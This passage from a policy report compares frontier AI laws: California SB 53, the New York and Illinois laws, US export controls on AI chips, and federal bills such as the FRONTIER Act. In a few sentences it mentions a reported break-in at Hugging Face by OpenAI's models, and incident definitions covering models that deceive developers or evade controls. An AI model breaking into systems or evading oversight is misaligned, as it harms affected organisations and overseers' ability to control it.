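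The startup has reporting duties, but SB 53's civil penalties (last row of the table) apply only to large frontier developers, so the state has few direct ways to enforce those duties.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York and Illinois have laws with much the same structure as California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and later amended to match SB 53 more closely, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The retailer, startup and laboratory would fall into much the same groups in all three states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws also let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent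 federal standards.

The biggest difference is over outside audits.

| Law | Does the developer publish a safety plan? | Must the developer hire an outside auditor? | Does the law protect whistleblowers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if large | No, but it must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, if large | No, but it must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | No |
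| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Yes |

Drafts of both earlier laws required audits. According to CSIS, California's legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of RAISE also had one, which legislators dropped after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Illinois kept the audit duty in its bill, which passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties (Fortune, 2026). New York has the shortest deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

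California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, since the governor's office listed mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal in November, after both had passed.

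Illinois has required audits, while California has concentrated on who is fit to carry them out. A mandatory audit is of little use if the auditors depend on a few large clients or don't know how to test a model, but a registry of auditors alone gives a developer with something to hide no reason to hire one. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like accounting firms. Accountants, though, check a company's books against detailed standards that the company didn't write, whereas these state laws let each developer write its own safety framework. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework, but not that the framework was adequate.

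*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this light approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The memo quotes Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

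### SB 53's first year

There is still little evidence on how SB 53 has worked. The main study is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026). It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check what the companies say.

More than ten months after SB 53 took effect, some basic questions were still unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues write that several choices would shape the system for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. SB 53 doesn't require companies to register, so each one decides from its own compute and revenue figures whether the law applies to it.

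The public can read the safety frameworks and the reports on new models, but not the incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of them until 2027. Until then, if few incidents become public, outsiders can't tell whether few happened, few were reported, or the definition of an incident excludes most of them.

In the best-known case, Pho reported that California said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason seems to be the law's definition, which mostly counts an incident as critical only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

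SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident in which a covered model acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in raised that risk, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting it. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

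SB 53 leaves out most near misses, which are especially useful when disasters are rare because officials can learn from them before anyone is hurt. This failure had nothing to do with where the compute threshold was set. Regulators can cover the right developers and still learn little if they ask them about the wrong events.

There is no public record of a penalty that would show how the attorney general interprets the law. Even a clear violation might cost a large developer little, since a $1 million penalty is less than 1% of the cost of a $150 million training run.

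### What SB 53 can teach about licensing

A transparency law can help a government estimate a licensing office's workload. Frontier developers have to publish a report for each new or substantially changed model, so the government can use the number of reports to roughly forecast the number of license applications. If ten developers each released six new or substantially changed models a year, and every one needed a license, the office would have to make 60 decisions a year. If each decision took a month, it would need to handle about five at a time.

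The reports also show whether developers can describe their tests clearly enough for an outsider to judge them. If experts can't tell from a published assessment whether a model is safe, officials would need more information to decide on a license. Ziosi and colleagues note that many governments will want to be confident that a model has been properly tested before they allow its release. They think California's experience can inform federal policy.

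SB 53 is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a license, because few developers have reason to shrink a model to avoid writing a report. Even if no models cluster just below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, some might if crossing it meant waiting months for permission. French firms stayed at 49 employees, at least on paper, because the duties that began at 50 were expensive.

SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little, in vague terms. A license applicant has a reason to promise a lot, because it has to persuade an official. Cautious frameworks written under SB 53 are therefore weak evidence of what the same companies would promise to get a license.

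Officials do not approve or reject models under SB 53, so the law provides no data on how often they would reject a safe model or approve a dangerous one, or on what the delays would cost.

### California's plans for 2027

In response to the break-ins of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

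The plan would also let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and would cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. A CSIS analysis that ran to June 2026 had found that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one. The November version goes further on shutdowns than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut their models down but left the attorney general to seek a court order.

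If legislators adopt these recommendations, California will move from requiring developers to publish information to requiring audits and giving the state power to block releases. The Governor of California's summary leaves open whether a model must pass independent testing before release or only undergo it. Requiring a pass would amount to licensing and bring back something close to the auditor's certificate that legislators dropped from SB 1047 in 2024. If only testing is required, a developer could release its model whatever the testers find, unless the state intervenes.

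## How do license exceptions work in US export controls?

US export law goes further than the state laws because it requires some companies to get permission in advance. The system dates from the early Cold War, and officials set performance limits for exported computers decades before the first large language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs it for civilian goods that also have military uses. Most exports need no license, so this system is tiered too, and much of an exporter's work is finding out which tier a sale belongs to.

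### From classification to application

An exporter first classifies the product using the government's control list, which gives each controlled item a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Most everyday goods aren't on the list and rarely need a license.

The exporter then checks where the item is going, who will use it and what for. BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important one for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. For AI chips, a buyer whose ultimate parent company is in China counts as Chinese wherever it operates. BIS also blacklists particular organizations, so a product that needs no license for most buyers in a country may need one for a particular university there.

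If these checks show that the sale needs a license, the exporter looks for a license exception and must meet all its conditions to use it. Few exceptions cover the most powerful chips. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), two long-standing exceptions for advanced chips exclude the most powerful ones if they are designed or marketed for data centers.

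An exporter that doesn't qualify for an exception has to apply for a license. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and follows a published review policy for each kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they consider the application with no presumption either way.

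A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying for licenses. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) predicted about 100 more applications a year as a result. The refusal rate can therefore be low even when the policy is strict.

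The exporter carries out every step before the license application. Like an EU provider that decides its hiring tool isn't high-risk, an exporter that wrongly concludes it needs no license can go ahead, and officials may find out only through an investigation.

### The AI Diffusion Framework's three groups

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the most ambitious use of this system for AI, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anyone in any country, but relaxed that requirement for most buyers through exceptions and favorable review policies.

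BIS started with a worldwide license requirement because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where exports needed no license. It also let BIS attach conditions to sales it had never controlled. For example, a data center in a friendly country could lose its easy access to chips if it rented them to Chinese customers.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
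|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The US and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the UK | Exception available, so almost unrestricted | Exception available, with security conditions |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel and Singapore | Exception for small orders, then presumed approval up to a national quota and presumed denial beyond it | Presumed denial, unless a company from the top group stored them securely |
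| Bottom | Macau and the countries in Group D:5 | Presumed denial | Presumed denial |

Membership depended on where the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. A Polish company's German branch was therefore outside the top group, and a Chinese company's German branch was in the bottom one.

### Small orders, national quotas and approved operators

The Framework measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

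The small-order exception, called LPP for "low processing performance", let each company in the middle group receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

Each country in the group also had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A supplier could have shipped 1,500 H100s to a Polish company under the exception without applying for a license. An order for 10,000 would have needed a license, which BIS would normally have granted if Poland had enough of its quota left.

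An order of 1,700 H100s is small only by the standards of the largest laboratories. Based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, that many chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 68 days. Running at half their top speed, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half months but need nearly four years to reach 10^26. Under the exception, universities, most companies, and anyone willing to stay a generation behind the frontier would not have needed a license.

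The annual limit covered everything a company received from all sellers. A seller knows only its own shipments, so it would have needed information from the buyer or BIS to be sure that an order qualified. A limit per company also gives a large buyer a reason to order through several companies, much as French firms had a reason to report 49 employees.

Data center operators could avoid the quotas by getting BIS to approve them as trusted recipients. An operator from the top group could obtain one "universal" approval if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-group countries and no more than 7% in any single country in the middle group. American operators also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. An American operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 250,000 outside the top group, but at most 70,000 in any one middle-group country. It would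 have needed at least four middle-group countries to use its full allowance.

Operators from the middle group needed a separate "national" approval for each country. BIS capped their computing power at a level about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The conditions for approval filled more than two pages of the Federal Register and covered ownership, physical security, supply chains and staff. Approving operators saves officials from deciding on every shipment, just as licensing AI developers would save them from deciding on every model.

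### Model weights above 10^26 FLOP

The Framework required a license for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the effective threshold could rise without an amendment whenever someone released a more powerful open model.

These exemptions make sense if the aim is to stop foreign rivals from getting a model they couldn't otherwise have. Restricting a closed model achieves little once anyone can download an equally good open one. But the exemption for open weights applied no matter how dangerous the model was. A developer could have escaped the control by publishing its weights, which nobody can undo. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a license, though some might have planned to publish anyway.

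BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn thought BIS had arguably been making such claims faster than it could enforce them, and doubted whether foreign developers would know about this one or submit to it. Model weights are also harder to police than chips because someone can copy them and send them abroad in moments, without a customs declaration.

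### Withdrawal before the main duties began

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Framework. On May 13, it began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Industry and allied governments had protested about the rule's likely effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS itself said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Poland, for example, a member of both NATO and the EU, was in the same group as countries that US officials regarded as likely routes for smuggling.

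The Framework's early withdrawal left a detailed design but almost no evidence of how well its limits would have worked. No company ever bought chips under the small-order exception, and no country reached its quota.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

BIS promised a replacement for the Framework but took 18 months to produce one. In the meantime, it relaxed the rules on direct sales to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25% fee. JD Supra (2026) describes the January rule as carrying out that policy.

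The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, about a third more than an H100's, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exports of these chips from the United States to users in China or Macau now get case-by-case review, provided the exporter certifies that:

- the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
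- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave.

The exporter also has to list any remote users from China and several other countries. If a company has shipped 200,000 of a chip to American customers, it can send at most 100,000 to China and Macau. The quota therefore grows with American sales, unlike the Framework's fixed national quotas, and is not directly tied to how dangerous an extra chip in China would be. In 2025, the Senate tried to give American buyers priority through the GAIN AI Act, a provision in the annual defense bill, but Congress left the provision out of the final text.

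More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. US approval also doesn't guarantee a sale. In December 2025, about a month before BIS posted the rule, White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip because of export controls could often rent one in a data center abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

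The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this practice. Under a recent executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

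An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or a Group D:5 country. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license, even if its chips arrived lawfully. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they may find it harder to buy more chips.

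The rule also requires a license for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The table shows how the rules apply in December 2026 to some typical transactions in data center chips. It assumes that no party is on a blacklist.

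| Transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Chips for a German company's own use in Germany | No |
| Chips for a Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes |
| Chips for an American company's own use in Singapore | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| H200s shipped from the US to a company in China | Yes, with case-by-case review if the exporter makes the certifications |
| More powerful chips for a company in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
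| H200s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Chips for a German data center that rents "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Yes, with case-by-case review |

BIS will consider a Chinese company's request for an H200 on its merits if the chip is going to China, but presumes it will refuse the request if the chip is going to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia. This is odd because American officials might find it easier to inspect the chip in Malaysia. One explanation is that BIS wrote the two policies at different times for different purposes, and the January rule makes an exception only for sales to China that meet its conditions.

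"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, at one data center or at several that work together as a unit. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about five months, but would take more than eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at half their peak speed. The threshold therefore separates ordinary cloud customers from companies training frontier models fairly well. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers, which would be awkward for one large training run but much less so for experiments or inference.

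The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance runs such systems and also trains large language models, so a data center that relied on the exemption would need to know which of the two ByteDance was doing with its chips.

When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS hasn't approved, BIS presumes the chip is a controlled data center chip. The November rule also leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption if the designer or its parent is in certain countries, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have AI chips made abroad under another description.

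The rule repealed most of the Framework, including the small-order exception and the control on model weights. BIS kept an exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing work. The Framework's 10^26 FLOP threshold is therefore no longer used in US export licensing, which now focuses on chips and access to them.

### Megaspeed

The November rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Megaspeed has reportedly acquired $4.6–4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). It is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

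Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. Nvidia's refusal to sell was its own decision and didn't bind other businesses, some of which sell servers containing its chips.

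Officials confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The lesson for licensing depends on facts that are still in dispute.

| What Megaspeed may have done | What would have failed | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought chips for use in Singapore that later served Chinese customers | The exemption for Singapore, because no official reviewed the purchases in advance | A license for sales to Singapore, required since November 2026 |
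| Rented computing power to Chinese companies | The scope of the rules, because BIS had put cloud computing outside them | A license for data centers, required since November 2026 |
| Hidden a Chinese parent company | Ownership checks, because the sales already needed a license | Better investigation of buyers |
| Sent chips to China | Tracking, because the transfer already needed a license | Inspections, or chips that report their location |

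None of these cases would have involved officials wrongly approving an application. The affair therefore shows little about how well BIS judges applications and more about what happens when it never reviews a sale.

The Megaspeed case is also weak evidence against exempting small orders. Megaspeed's reported purchases were about 80 times the Framework's annual limit for one company. If all the chips had been H100s, they would have totaled nearly three times Singapore's quota. The Framework would have required a license or an approved operator for almost all of them. The exemption that may have failed covered a whole country, with no limit on how much any buyer there could order.

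It is less clear whether the rentals broke the law. In Wiley's reading, the old rules didn't stop data centers from offering remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". If Wiley is right, a company that only rented out its chips was using a gap that BIS had known about since at least 2014.

The authorities were also slow. A year and a half passed between the request for Nvidia's records and the new license requirement for Singapore. House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions inside the administration over the alleged transfers.

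### Blacklisted buyers and foreign subsidiaries

Other cases look more like enforcement failures. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by institutions that the US had already blacklisted. Honest exporters can use a blacklist to avoid prohibited buyers, but it does little to stop resellers who conceal the final customer.

Buying through an affiliate is another way around a blacklist. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed organizations to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. This leaves a gap in the rule that sometimes lets an unlisted affiliate buy what its parent can't, without any deception.

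Poorly drafted or half-withdrawn rules can also create confusion about which exports need a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether this had been true all along, and that an 18-month gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. BIS probably added to the confusion when it stopped enforcing the Framework without formally repealing it, because the Framework had restated some older requirements and companies couldn't tell which ones still applied.

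### China's draft list

China has proposed its own licensing system for AI exports, which covers the technology more directly than the American one. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

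| | US rules in December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Chips, and large-scale access to them | Listed AI technologies, including some models |
| Remote use | License for renting out computing power above 12 million TPP | No control on using models through websites, apps or programming interfaces |
| Published technology | No specific control on model weights, open or closed | Exempt if already public through open-source releases or papers |
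| New open-source exports | No specific control on model weights | Simplified licensing |

The draft would require a license to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but would let foreign customers use the same model on servers in China. This is almost the reverse of the American concern with remote access. The rule makes sense for a government that wants to keep control of the technology while selling the service, because a company that runs a model at home can cut off a customer and doesn't have to hand over the weights.

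China's draft also treats open models more cautiously than the Framework did. The Framework exempted any model whose weights had been published. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public but still requires a simplified license for open-source exports. Officials could apparently examine a restricted model before its weights become public, when a refusal would still have some effect. How much this would slow Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, depends on how simple the license is and how many models the final list covers.

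Until the ministry issues that list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the ministry can refuse a registration, companies already effectively need a license.

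## How would federal approval work under the US bills?

Releasing an AI model in the United States doesn't require a federal license, although selling an advanced chip to a Chinese company does. Several bills in Congress would give the government more control over releases. As of early December 2026, only one of the main bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, clearly requires approval before release. Most of the others would let a developer release a model unless the government stopped it. The Trump administration has been reviewing new models without waiting for a statute.

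### The 2023 argument for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, makes the best-known academic case for licensing. It argues that frontier models cause three problems for regulators. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Once a model is in use, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. And a model's abilities tend to spread, because other people can steal the model, copy it or build something similar. All three are reasons to examine a model before release, when the developer can still fix it or hold it back.

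Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply. To secure compliance, they considered both licensing and a regulator with ordinary enforcement powers. Their argument supports early scrutiny more strongly than it supports licensing. If officials knew about each release in advance and could stop it, they could address all three problems without making every developer wait for permission. Licensing is necessary only if officials would often miss a dangerous model or act too late.

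Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took up the idea the same year. A framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The license seems to have covered the company, so officials might not have had to approve each model.

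### Hawley and Blumenthal's test without a pass mark

The two senators' later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is milder. It would have the Energy Department test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and training details. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

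This resembles a license, because releasing a model would be unlawful until the developer had taken part in the department's tests. But the model would not have to pass them. The department would send the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could then release the model even if it had done badly on every test. Within 360 days, the department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements it recommended. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

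Officials could still delay a release by demanding more information, which the developer must supply. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define when a developer has done enough. If the department kept asking, the developer would have to keep waiting or release the model and risk the fine. After 90 days the fine would be at least $90 million, which a large laboratory could pay but most startups couldn't.

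In September 2026, the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Congress as a whole was moving slowly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

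The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought the override made it harmful on balance. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's main safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act.

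The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines compute, revenue and spending. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
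| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

A company must pass both financial tests to move up a tier. One that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier and wouldn't need a safety framework. California's SB 53 has the same weakness of regulating rich companies lightly if they have no revenue. FRONTIER improves on the California law's definition of an incident by including loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

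The bill's licensing system covers the verifiers, not the developers they assess. A new official in the Commerce Department would license verifiers after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

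The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. That standard could be very permissive. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 30% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $15 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. The people harmed might also not be the ones who benefit.

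### How FRONTIER would stop a model

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts up to 90 days and can continue after that only with a new finding. If the Secretary issued one right after the other, the developer could be stopped for 135 days before the government had to make its case again. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

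This is blocking power on the ladder of treatments. It requires a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be "present or impending", but the bill doesn't plainly require the harm itself to be close. Read literally, the bill would cover a model that creates a risk today of an attack next year. The hypothetical model above, with its 30% chance of disaster, could therefore satisfy its verifier and still be eligible for suspension.

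The usual weakness of blocking power is that officials find out too late, and a verifier with access to internal records would help with that. But only very large developers need one. Smaller developers can publish their report on the day they release the model, so Commerce might get no warning. If the developer has published the weights, an order the next day can't retrieve them.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

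### Are there enough people to do the reviewing?

Critics of licensing often object that the government has too few people who can evaluate a frontier model. The objection also applies to FRONTIER, although the bill requires no approvals. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the new Commerce office would have, including writing rules for verifiers and licensing them, reviewing incident reports, and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. Many of the rules would be due within 180 days.

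An approval system would add a decision on every model. At the earlier estimate of 60 new or substantially changed models a year, about 15 reviews would be under way at any time if each took 90 days instead of a month. With ten reviewers on each, the office would need 150 people, who would cost $60 million a year at $400,000 each, including overhead. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. So Congress could afford the staff, but finding 150 qualified people is harder because AI companies want to hire them too.

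Using private verifiers avoids government pay scales and hiring rules, but it doesn't create more experts. FRONTIER's requirement that verifiers be independent of the industry may rule out some of the best-qualified people, depending on how strictly officials apply it to those who have worked for an AI company. A shortage of experts would leave some dangerous models unexamined under FRONTIER, while under an approval system it would make safe models wait for approval.

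The best answer to the capacity objection is probably to review fewer models, by exempting minor updates and giving most attention to models with dangerous skills. That requires a workable definition of a new model. FRONTIER's definition of a substantial modification includes adding a feature or publishing the weights, if the change requires a new risk assessment. If every such modification needed approval, there could be far more than 60 cases a year.

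### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its harm threshold is close to FRONTIER's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

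The bigger difference between FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft is the procedure, although headlines concentrated on the 50 deaths. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary issues an order that the developer can contest, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

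The evaluators would also be weaker. They could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock predicted they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

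Hashim does say the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised to revise it and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

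FRONTIER's short provisional order seems a better compromise than requiring a court's permission first, because it lets officials act quickly and makes them justify their action soon afterward. Requiring permission works poorly in emergencies, and the developer will usually have the evidence about a new model. Still, a company that the government had recently punished had an understandable reason to want a judge involved first.

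### What the administration already does

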